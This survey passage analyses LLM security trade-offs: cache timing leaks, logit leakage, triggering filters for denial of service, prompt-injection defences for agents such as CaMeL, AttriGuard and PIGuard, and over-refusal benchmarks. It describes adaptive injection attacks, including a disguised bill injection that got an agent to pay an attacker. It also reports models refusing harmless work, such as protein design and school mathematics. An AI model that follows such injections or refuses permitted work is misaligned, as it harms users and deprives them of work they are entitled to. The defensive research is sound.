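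Giving each customer a separate cache closes the leak, but the provider then has to process the same opening again for every customer. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, measured this on their own servers. Against a 14-billion-parameter model, one attack identified the first token of a hidden detail for 92% of targets. Separate caches cut this to 0.5% or less but made the median wait for a reply's first token 44% to 46% longer. With an 8-billion-parameter model under heavy load, a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many requests.

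Yan and Zhang propose keeping the shared cache and hiding its speed only when someone appears to be guessing at a secret. Guessing requires trying many different continuations of the same opening, which ordinary users rarely do. When Yan and Zhang's software detects this pattern, it delays replies until they look uncached. In their tests, an ordinary request for sensitive material took 150 milliseconds, and the same request during an attack took 418. The delay also affects legitimate users who ask during an attack. Addagada suggests sharing only the part of the cache that holds common text, and estimates that this would keep 93% of the benefit when almost all of the prompt is common and 63% when about 70% is. Nobody has yet measured this on a running system.

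### What probabilities and refusals give away

Some providers let developers see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. These numbers also contain information about the model itself. In its last step, a model multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W · h

If h has only 4,000 numbers, the scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. Outsiders can observe this limit, and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) used it to infer design details that companies had kept secret, tell models apart and detect some kinds of update. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) tried an extraction attack on OpenAI's production models with the company's permission.

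The effective remedies are to change the model's architecture, which is expensive, or to remove a feature that lets developers make chosen tokens more or less likely, which some legitimate products need. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs* recommends neither, arguing that the leak does little harm and lets customers check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them.

A visible refusal reveals much less, at most one bit, but an attacker can find the boundary between what the filter blocks and what it allows by changing a request slightly and trying again. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers needed no feedback except whether each request was flagged. A provider could hide its refusals, but then honest users would not know that a filter had changed their answer.

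### Setting off a filter on purpose

An attacker can also exploit a filter's false positives to stop someone else from using a model. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes two ways to do this. In one, the attacker adds text to the template that a victim's software wraps around every request, and the safeguard mistakes the result for something dangerous. In the other, the attacker corrupts the data used to fine-tune the safeguard. In both cases, the system refuses the victim's harmless requests. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as a form of denial of service, alongside attacks that overload a model with work.

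The template attack requires access to the victim's software, and the victim can end it by finding and deleting the added text. With an agent, an attacker may not need that access, because the agent reads web pages and emails that anyone can write. The coding test in which Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier diverted most requests to an older model suggests that this could work. The injected text probably often set off the classifier, although the attacker was only trying to hijack the agent. Someone could set off a classifier deliberately to keep agents off a website or to disable a competitor's customer-service bot.

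Filters that block more readily are easier to misuse in this way. A provider could help victims by telling them which passage triggered the filter, but an attacker could use the same information to evade it.

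## What it costs an agent to resist prompt injection

Models still follow some of the instructions that outsiders plant in emails and web pages, so developers add defences outside the model. These range from filters that delete suspicious text to settings that disable some of the agent's abilities. Stricter defences generally stop more attacks but also prevent the agent from doing some of the work its users want.

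### AgentDojo and its two scores

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools and data in four settings: a bank account, a Slack workspace, travel booking, and an office suite with email, a calendar and files. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 35 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Testers run the ordinary tasks alone, then pair each task with the attacker goals for the same setting and plant an injection in something the agent will read.

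The first test measures benign utility (the share of ordinary tasks completed) and the second measures the attack success rate. The benchmark is small, and in studies that use only 57 of its tasks, one task changes benign utility by almost two percentage points.

AgentDojo's ready-made injections have fixed wording, so a defence can do well by recognising that wording. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues adapted their attacks to eight defences and got past all of them, with success rates above 50%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also adapted their attacks and broke most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. Their attackers knew how each defence worked and had ample computing power, and people helped refine some of the attacks.

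That study shows that a determined expert can break most filters and most defences based on prompting or training. But it included no defence that limits what the agent can do, as *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Filters on tool results

A filter checks each tool result before it reaches the agent and removes anything that looks like an instruction. PIGuard is a small classifier of this kind, designed to reduce over-blocking. Ma and colleagues split every tool result into sentences and deleted the ones PIGuard flagged.

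The open-weight model DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of ordinary tasks without a defence. PIGuard lowered this to 54.4% because the filter also deleted harmless text that the agent needed. It reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from below 10% to zero.

AutoDojo tests whether such a zero attack success rate holds against an attacker who adapts. It starts with known injections and counts how often each one succeeds across several user requests. A language model then uses the results to generate possible reasons why some attempts failed and write a new injection, which the software tests. This cycle runs six times for each of the attacker's goals. The attacker never sees the user's request or the agent's internals, and does not know which defence is running. Even so, attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with PIGuard succeeded 8.2% of the time, and 13.2% in the banking tasks.

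On GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with fixed injections to 28.0% with adapted ones. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in a file that an attacker had altered. PIGuard deleted the fixed injection, which addressed the agent directly. The adapted injection contained no obvious instruction and looked like part of the bill, so PIGuard left it in and the agent paid the attacker.

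DataFilter, a language model that reads the user's request along with each tool result, removes far less of the useful text. It lowered benign utility by at most about five points on any of the five models in the main tests. But on GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks got past it 33.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the fixed attacks.

An adaptive test with a weak attacker makes a defence look stronger than it is. AutoDojo succeeded 4.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash protected by PIGuard. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked the same combination and succeeded 52.5% of the time. They used a different sample of AgentDojo cases, allowed 200 attempts at each one, and let the attacker see what the defence had blocked.

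However, more information did not always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo's attacker the scores from the PIGuard filter and the reasons for each failure, the attacker's success rate on GPT-4o mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker focused on getting text past the filter, and that text was less effective at manipulating the agent.

### How much the user leaves to the agent

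Filters work best when the user has said exactly what to do. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. In a fully specified task, the request contains everything the agent needs, such as a new address to enter in the user's profile. In the middle group, the user names the action but leaves a detail for the agent to look up, as in "pay the bill in this file". In the most open group, the user also leaves the choice of action to the agent, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list.

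AutoDojo succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash in 26.0% of fully specified cases, 36.6% of the middle group and 62.5% of the most open cases. In banking, the rates ranged from 13.9% for fully specified tasks to 66.7% for the most open, but the 66.7% figure comes from a single task paired with nine attacker goals. Only four tasks across all the settings tested were fully open.

The pattern was less regular on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with 12 fully open tasks. Fully specified tasks were again the safest, but on Gemini the middle group was more vulnerable than the most open one. Giving the agent exact instructions seems to help, but the evidence doesn't show that risk keeps rising as tasks become more open.

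An agent is supposed to follow the instructions on its to-do list, so an attacker who adds an item doesn't need to disguise it. A defence can still limit the damage by restricting which actions the list can trigger.

### Checking why the agent wants to act

AttriGuard ignores the wording of the injection and tests whether the agent would take the same action without being pushed. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's email, and one message tells the agent to forward the sales figures to a stranger. The check has four steps:

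1. The agent reads the original emails and proposes its next action, which here is to forward the figures.
2. A language model rewrites the emails to keep the facts but weaken the commands. "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent.
3. The agent chooses its next action again, with the same request and the same history of actions but the rewritten emails.
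4. If the second run proposes an equivalent action, the software allows the first. Otherwise it blocks the action and tells the agent to return to the user's task.

Requiring exact matches would be too strict, since a model may word the same summary differently each time. When both runs use the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the proposed action still fits the user's request. The rewritten text is only for checking, because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues had an agent work from the rewritten text alone, benign utility fell from 70.6% to 61.8%.

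AttriGuard stopped all the fixed attacks on AgentDojo. Adaptive attacks succeeded in four of 61 cases (6.6%) on Gemini 2.5 Flash and six of 61 (9.8%) on Llama 3.3 70B. Three other defences on Gemini let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of adaptive attacks.

AttriGuard's effect on ordinary work was small but uneven. On Llama, benign utility fell from 59.8% to 54.4%, with a drop of about 20 points in the travel tasks, where long chains of actions made the two runs more likely to differ. On Gemini, it rose from 57.6% to 67.4%. A security check shouldn't make an agent better at ordinary tasks, so the rise probably comes from chance or from an extra instruction that AttriGuard adds to the prompt. The average time per task on Gemini rose from 11 seconds to 32.

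Two choices by He and colleagues make AttriGuard look somewhat better than it would in ordinary use. They used a stricter setting for the adaptive attacks than for the main measurements of benign utility. In a separate test on GPT-4.1 mini, the stricter setting lowered benign utility by about three more points. They also excluded tasks in which the user lets outside text decide the action completely, such as working through a to-do list that an attacker can edit. This is a reasonable limit on the defence's scope and removed only four tasks, but they are among those where an agent most needs protection.

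### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. It uses two language models. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that carries out the request. The quarantined model processes emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.

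Take the request to find the latest travel itinerary and forward the flight number to the user's partner. The planner can write the whole program without reading any email:

1. Search the mailbox for the latest itinerary.
2. Ask the reader to extract the flight number.
3. Look up the partner's address in the user's contacts.
4. Send the flight number to that address.

An injection in the itinerary might fool the reader, but the reader can only return text for step 2. So the partner might receive a wrong flight number or a strange message, but the injection can't add a fifth step that emails the sales figures to someone else.

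Suppose the user says, "Do what this email asks." The planner has to write the program before anyone has read the email, so it doesn't know whether the sender wants a meeting, a payment or a copy of a contract. It could prepare for some possibilities, such as by having the program add a meeting to the calendar if the email proposes one. The sender can then choose among the prepared actions, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call "branch steering". If the sender asks for anything else, the task fails. A planner that prepared for every possible request would complete the task, but it would also let the sender use any of the agent's tools.

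The same limit affects other work in which one step depends on what the last one revealed. An agent debugging a program needs to read an error message before it knows which file to open. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks CaMeL lost failed because the plan was set too early. In some others, a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. CaMeL's program, already written, used the wrong data without detecting the mismatch.

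A request to pay the bill in a file falls between these extremes. The planner can plan the payment, but the amount and account number have to come from the file. CaMeL therefore also needs security policies, which are rules about where data may go. A strict policy would block any payment to an account number from an untrusted file, including many legitimate payments. A looser policy would let the agent pay a forged bill while following its plan exactly.

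Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces benign utility vary widely. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the loss was 25 to 51 points, depending on the model, while adaptive attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time. Tests by He and colleagues found losses of 20 and 23 points on two models. CaMeL was also slow, averaging 165 seconds per task on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11 seconds without a defence.

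Stronger models seem to lose less performance, as they are better at anticipating what a plan will need. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found an average loss of 21.6 points across five models, but 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these figures don't include losses from policies blocking legitimate actions.

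Their extension, multi-CaMeL, stops an injection from passing from one protected agent to another as a trusted instruction. Each agent sends instructions and data to the next one separately, and software rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. This reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero, but lowered benign utility on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points, or by less than one point for the two strongest models.

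These attacks were all fixed, and even without CaMeL they succeeded only 1.5% of the time on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5, so the test can't show how much protection CaMeL adds for those models. The better reason to trust CaMeL is its design. Its planner never reads the injection, so an attacker can't influence the planner by rewording the injection. But the design depends on the software that tracks the data, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that this software misses some indirect ways untrusted data can affect a value.

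### Fixed policies for each task

A stolen or misused login can look legitimate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without specifying which actions it is authorised to take. A task policy specifies them by listing the tools the agent may use for one request and, where necessary, the permitted recipients, accounts or web addresses. If a user asks the agent to share a report with Alice, the policy can allow sharing only with Alice. Unlike CaMeL's program, the policy doesn't set the order of the steps, so the agent can still change its approach as it reads.

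Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, tested how much protection depends on who writes the policy. They used diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. Their system, CoDA, rules out forbidden tools and values at every revision. No attack succeeded when people had checked and revised the policies over several rounds, even with 100 attempts per scenario.

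When a language model wrote each policy once, without human review, adaptive attacks succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the other three settings. The software enforced both kinds of policy in the same way, so the failures came from rules that allowed too much. A company can justify reviewing the policy for a task its agent performs every day, but someone using a general assistant constantly makes new requests, and nobody will revise a policy several times for each one.

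Benign utility also depends on how predictable the work is. Ma and colleagues tested three related defences. Progent uses a language model to write a policy and update it as the agent works. DRIFT plans the agent's actions in advance and uses a language model to check departures from the plan. ROPE, which some of the same researchers designed, blocks a sensitive action if a detail such as the recipient comes from untrusted text. The results below are for DeepSeek-v4-Flash on AgentDojo.

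| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 45.6% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 91.2% | 2.3% | 14.7% |
| Progent (task policy) | 78.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT (plan and checks) | 59.6% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| ROPE (check on origin of data) | 73.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL (planning before reading) | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

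The adaptive attacks did worse than the fixed ones on the undefended model because AutoDojo had to produce new wording even when an existing injection worked better. A real attacker could use whichever was more effective.

Progent, which looks like a good compromise here, did much worse on AgentDyn, whose less predictable tasks involve GitHub, shopping and daily errands. GPT-4o mini completed 46.7% of those tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 36.7% to 1.7%. With ROPE, the two models completed 43.3% and 25.0% respectively. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive policies for each setting, but they cite an earlier evaluation in which it completed none of the tasks.

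### Forbidding dangerous combinations

Developers can also decide in advance that no agent should have too many powers at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta" but covers harmful actions as well as data theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, the rule says, an agent should have at most two of these powers in a session:

- reading untrusted input
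- access to private data or sensitive systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which needs all three powers. A developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, block its access to the rest of the mailbox, or have it write drafts for the user to send. Each change removes something people want, though someone who would read every reply anyway may lose little by sending the drafts themselves.

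The Rule of Two is easy to apply and doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it is a design guideline, so it has no attack success rate or benign utility of its own. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of powers "safe", which is too generous for an agent that reads strangers' web pages and can spend money, unless the developer counts the payment system as sensitive. The rule limits an agent's powers only within a single session, so it also fails if an injection gets into the notes the agent keeps between sessions.

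### Asking the user

According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three powers should work under supervision, for example by asking a person to approve its actions. In principle, the agent can still complete every legitimate task, because the user can approve it. Asking for approval also shows the user actions that the agent might leave out of its final reply.

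In practice, people who see many permission prompts stop reading them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of them. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and should be approved, so that figure doesn't prove users were careless. But someone who has had good reason to click "yes" dozens of times is poorly prepared to notice a request that came from an attacker. The agent also has to wait for an answer, which defeats the purpose of leaving it to work alone.

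A sandbox can reduce permission prompts by letting the agent act freely within set limits and ask only when it needs to go beyond them. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. Each remaining prompt would be more likely to matter. This works only if the sandbox has no overlooked way out, such as the DNS lookups that leaked data from two commercial products. Sandboxing also suits coding better than email, where the task is often to send a message to someone outside.

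### Switching features off

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026 for people at unusually high risk of attack, such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations. The mode removes some of the choices that a user or a model could get wrong. It restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT makes no live requests to outside sites, and it turns off features such as agent mode and deep research.

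An agent can use stored pages to keep private data from getting out. This closes the side channel in which an injection puts the data into a web address, but stored pages can still contain injections that make an answer misleading.

Users can predict what they lose in Lockdown Mode, which is an advantage over a filter that occasionally deletes a necessary sentence. They know they can't hand a website task to the agent, and can turn the mode off or do the task themselves. Someone who mainly asks ChatGPT to edit uploaded documents may hardly notice the mode, but someone who bought it to do research on the live web loses most of what they paid for.

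### Defences that seem to cost nothing

Some defences appear to stop attacks without making the agent any worse at ordinary tasks. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Pictionary, which converts every tool result into an image of its text. Models can read the image but are less likely to follow instructions in it, probably because developers train them to follow instructions mainly in text. The researchers tested Pictionary against automated adaptive attacks and against seven experts who spent a total of 144 hours trying to break it.

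With Pictionary, the worst-case attack success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks, combining all these attacks, fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. On a benchmark of customer service tasks, three models lost only 0.9 to 2.1 points of benign utility. In coding, where one misread character can break a program, Kimi K2.6 lost no utility, but Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini each lost 9 to 10 points. The loss therefore depends on the task and the model. Pictionary doesn't protect against attacks delivered as images, and further training on instructions in images weakens it.

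A defence can also correct an unrelated fault, which makes any loss in usefulness harder to see. In tests by He and colleagues, Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, completed 78.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% for the original model. Much of the gain seems to have come from better formatting. The original often made small mistakes when it called a tool, such as leaving out a bracket, and the extra training corrected this. Fixed attacks almost never worked on the new model, but adaptive ones succeeded 24.6% of the time.

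Adding more defences doesn't reliably help either. *Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 configurations of 13 defences on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no defence, the agent completed 32 of 40 ordinary tasks (80.0%). One set of four defences stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only two tasks (5.0%). A simpler pair of defences marked where untrusted text began and ended, and limited the agent to the tools it needed. With that pair, the agent completed 31 tasks (77.5%), and 0.4% of fixed attacks succeeded.

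Both combinations failed 8.0% of the time under adaptive attacks, but the agent failed 29 more of the 40 tasks with the four defences than with the pair. In 30 of the 38 tasks it failed with the four defences, they had interfered with one another, for example when one removed information that the next needed to approve an action. After Chen and colleagues repaired these conflicts, the agent completed 35.0% of its tasks, still less than half as many as with the pair.

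## Why harmless requests get blocked, and how it is measured

Models and classifiers usually block a harmless request because it resembles harmful ones. A single figure is a poor measure of how often this happens, because the rate varies greatly by subject and the best-known tests have become too easy for current models.

### How training ties refusal to harmless wording

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. But most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. For example, a request for a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers, is also a request for help making a video. The training example doesn't mark which part of the request justified the refusal, so the model can learn to associate all of it with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls the harmless parts "refusal triggers".

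To test this explanation, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training requests and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a cabinet and retrieving documents legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything and trained it on the original harmful requests. This training raised the model's refusal rate on the harmless rewrites from 3.6% to 100%.

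Developers normally include harmless examples as well, and training then reduces a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests)

With α set to 0.2, the model still refused 71.4% of the rewrites. It refused less often as the wording moved further from the original, but even the group that included a vague question about safely obtaining documents from an office was refused 45.4% of the time.

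The model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when the harmless examples came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, but 1% when Xue and colleagues used 248 harmless requests made from the triggers. No commercial model refuses 96% of school mathematics problems, so the experiment exaggerates the effect, but it supports the explanation.

Harmless requests can resemble harmful ones in overall meaning as well as in particular words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from student teams defending live computer systems in a US competition. It tested how well different features of a request predicted whether models would refuse it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Attack-related words and claims of permission scored 0.57, while a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored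 0.83.

Models can also be inconsistent about which harmless requests they refuse. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, assembled about 10,000 harmless prompts, including several paraphrases of each original. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of them. By the paper's measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals strongly contradicted its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

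### The threshold trade-off

A classifier blocks any text that scores above its threshold. In practice, some harmless texts score higher than some harmful ones, so any threshold will block some harmless texts or let some harmful ones through. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this overlap in complete replies from Qwen2.5 7B, scored by how strongly the model expected a warning to follow. Scoring the replies while the model was still writing them reduced the overlap.

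Suppose the scores of harmless requests form a bell curve centred on 0, and the scores of harmful requests form one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |

A graph of this trade-off shows the share of harmless requests blocked on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful requests caught on the vertical axis. A system that blocks nothing sits at the bottom left, and one that blocks everything sits at the top right. Random blocking gives a straight diagonal between them. A useful classifier's curve lies above the diagonal, rising steeply at first and then flattening out. In the example, lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches another 34% of harmful requests and blocks about another 2% of harmless ones. Lowering it to 1 catches a further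 34% of harmful requests but blocks nearly another 14% of harmless ones.

The operator can only choose a point on the classifier's curve, but a better classifier can catch more harmful requests while blocking the same share of harmless ones. If harmful scores were centred on 4 instead of 2, a threshold of 3 would catch 84% of harmful requests and block only 0.13% of harmless ones.

Large services have to keep the share of harmless requests they block very low, and a classifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it works under that limit. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that letting a safety classifier reason before it answered improved its overall accuracy. But when the threshold was set to block at most 1% of harmless texts, it caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

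Researchers often test detectors at much higher false-positive rates. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of the detectors they attacked to flag 5% of harmless prompts. That is about a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's latest published classifier system flags. In the bell-curve example, a classifier that catches 64% of harmful requests at a 5% false-positive rate catches only 10% at a 0.05% rate.

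### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on how common harm is as well as on the classifier:

precision = r·b / [r·b + f·(1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate (the share of all exchanges that are harmful), r is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags.

In a hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges, one in a million is harmful, or ten in total. If the service's classifier flags 0.05% of all exchanges, it produces 5,000 flags. Even if it catches all ten harmful exchanges, 4,990 of those flags (99.8%) are false. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only ten of the 10 million exchanges.

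Tests usually contain a far larger share of harmful cases than this. In *StepShield* (2026), which tests ways of detecting agents that misbehave, 8.1% of the cases involved misbehaviour. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4% of those and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest, so 60% of its alerts were correct. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86% but wrongly flagged 78% of the rest, so only 8.9% of its alerts were correct. If misbehaviour occurred once in a million cases, even the judge, with the same error rates, would raise about 59,000 false alerts for each correct one.

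*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could predict an agent's misconduct, using a base rate of 8%. No model caught at least three quarters of the bad cases while keeping precision at 70% or more. The same arithmetic applies outside safety, for example to software that checks citations. *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates that if 2% of references are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms.

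A classifier with low precision can still be worth using, depending on the harm it prevents. The illustrative classifier blocks 499 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, which may be reasonable for stopping help with a nerve agent but absurd for stopping an insult. Its low precision also makes a single flag very weak evidence against a user. At five minutes each, checking the 5,000 flags by hand would take a reviewer about 417 hours.

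### Small error rates over many steps

An agent may pass through the same filter hundreds of times in one task. The formula for repeated injection attempts applies to false alarms too. With a chance p of a false alarm at each harmless step, the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A false-positive rate of 0.05% per step therefore interrupts about 9.5% of runs with 200 steps. A rate of 0.5% interrupts about 63%.

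False alarms cluster by subject, so they are not independent. A filter might stop an agent that repairs web servers on almost every run and never stop one that sorts invoices. It would then interrupt a smaller share of all runs than the formula predicts, but some users could hardly use an agent.

An attacker who retries benefits from the same formula, because only one attempt has to succeed, whereas the legitimate agent needs all 200 steps to get through.

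An honest user can also retry, but is less likely to succeed. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) took harmless prompts that six models had refused and sent each one to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of the prompts with clear verdicts drew a mixture of refusals and answers. The share rose to between 22% and 35% under a looser way of counting, but Jordan concludes that a first refusal is usually stable.

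When a model refuses a request, a person can reword it or do that part of the work another way. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *RefusalBench* that in an automated process, one refusal can end the whole job. They cite an earlier test of agents on protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task.

### Tests of over-refusal

The best-known test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts in ten categories, written by hand to resemble unsafe ones. One asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench applies the same idea to 80,000 prompts and reports that, across 32 models, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

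In August 2026 Jordan ran several of these tests on two models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5), Google (Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and OpenAI (GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6 Sol). The third column below gives the range of refusals that the six models wrote themselves. The last two columns separate Opus 5's own refusals from requests that Anthropic's classifier blocked.

| Test | Prompts | Refusals by the six models | Refused by Opus 5 | Blocked by Opus 5's classifier |
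|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4–2.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| PHTest, harmless part | 2,027 | 1.5–5.7% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| OR-Bench, hard part | 1,319 | 6.2–32.8% | 6.2% | 17.4% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2–45.2% | 15.7% | 13.0% |

XSTest is now so easy that it no longer separates current models. Newer tests still separate them, but this may be partly because their prompts are less clearly harmless. PHTest, for example, labels some prompts controversial rather than harmless, and Haiku 4.5 refused 20.1% of the controversial prompts, compared with 5.7% of the harmless ones.

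The table also shows how much the measured block rate depends on which layer a test examines. On the hard part of OR-Bench, 23.6% of prompts to Opus 5 were blocked, and the classifier accounted for 73.7% of those blocks. A researcher who counted only refusals written by the model would report a rate of 6.2%.

Counting stock refusal phrases, a common shortcut, can overstate or understate how often a model refuses. Across all of Jordan's prompts, including the harmful ones, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while two language-model judges gave it 20.9%. The phrase count was higher because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, which words its refusals more conversationally, the phrase count gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%.

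Even an easy test can reveal what a defence costs. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, compared defences for diffusion language models. Self-Reminder adds a reminder to behave responsibly to each prompt, and RPO adds a piece of text that a program has optimised for safety. ReFuse, the researchers' own method, reads the model's internal activity before any text appears. These are the results for the model LLaDA:

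| Defence | Average attack success | Ordinary questions refused | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29% | 0.00% | 12.22% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.41% | 0.93% | 20.56% |
| RPO | 43.46% | 0.19% | 28.33% |
| ReFuse | 3.31% | 0.74% | 15.56% |

On XSTest, Self-Reminder added 8.34 percentage points of refusals and RPO added 16.11. On the ordinary questions, which covered science, mathematics and programming, both seemed to do almost no harm, and RPO seemed to do less than Self-Reminder. A developer who tested only those questions would have missed nearly all of the over-refusal and chosen the worse defence. ReFuse blocked far more attacks than either and added only 3.34 points on XSTest, so better protection doesn't always mean more over-refusal.

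The costs also vary by model. On Dream-7B, RPO roughly doubled XSTest refusals, from 28% to 58%, while Self-Reminder left them about the same.

### Harmful and harmless requests side by side

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, show that this can happen in tests of encoded prompts, which usually include no harmless ones. They replaced letters with look-alike characters in 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, then gave both sets to four small open-weight models.

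In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the requests were encoded with look-alike characters, it refused 99% of each. Qwen2.5 7B refused a similar share of the encoded harmful requests (91%), but only 30% of the encoded harmless ones.

Tests of this kind place the encoded text in a template that tells the model the text is encoded, and sometimes the template, rather than the encoding, caused the extra refusals. When Zhang and colleagues put plain text in the template, they found that the template had made two of the four models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The result also depends on which encoding is used. With a different one, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones.

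Few honest users write in look-alike characters, so refusing all such text might be a sensible policy. But the usual test can't distinguish a model that follows this policy from one that judges each request well. The over-refusal tests XSTest and OR-Bench can't either, because they contain no encoded prompts.

A simple way to combine the two kinds of request is to subtract one refusal rate from the other:

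J = (share of harmful requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused)

Statisticians call this Youden's J. It is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds equally often. *RefusalBench* uses it to compare 19 models on protein design. Its 141 prompts come in sets of three, which ask for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Some results from May 2026:

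| Model | Harmless proteins refused | Most hazardous proteins refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100.0% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |

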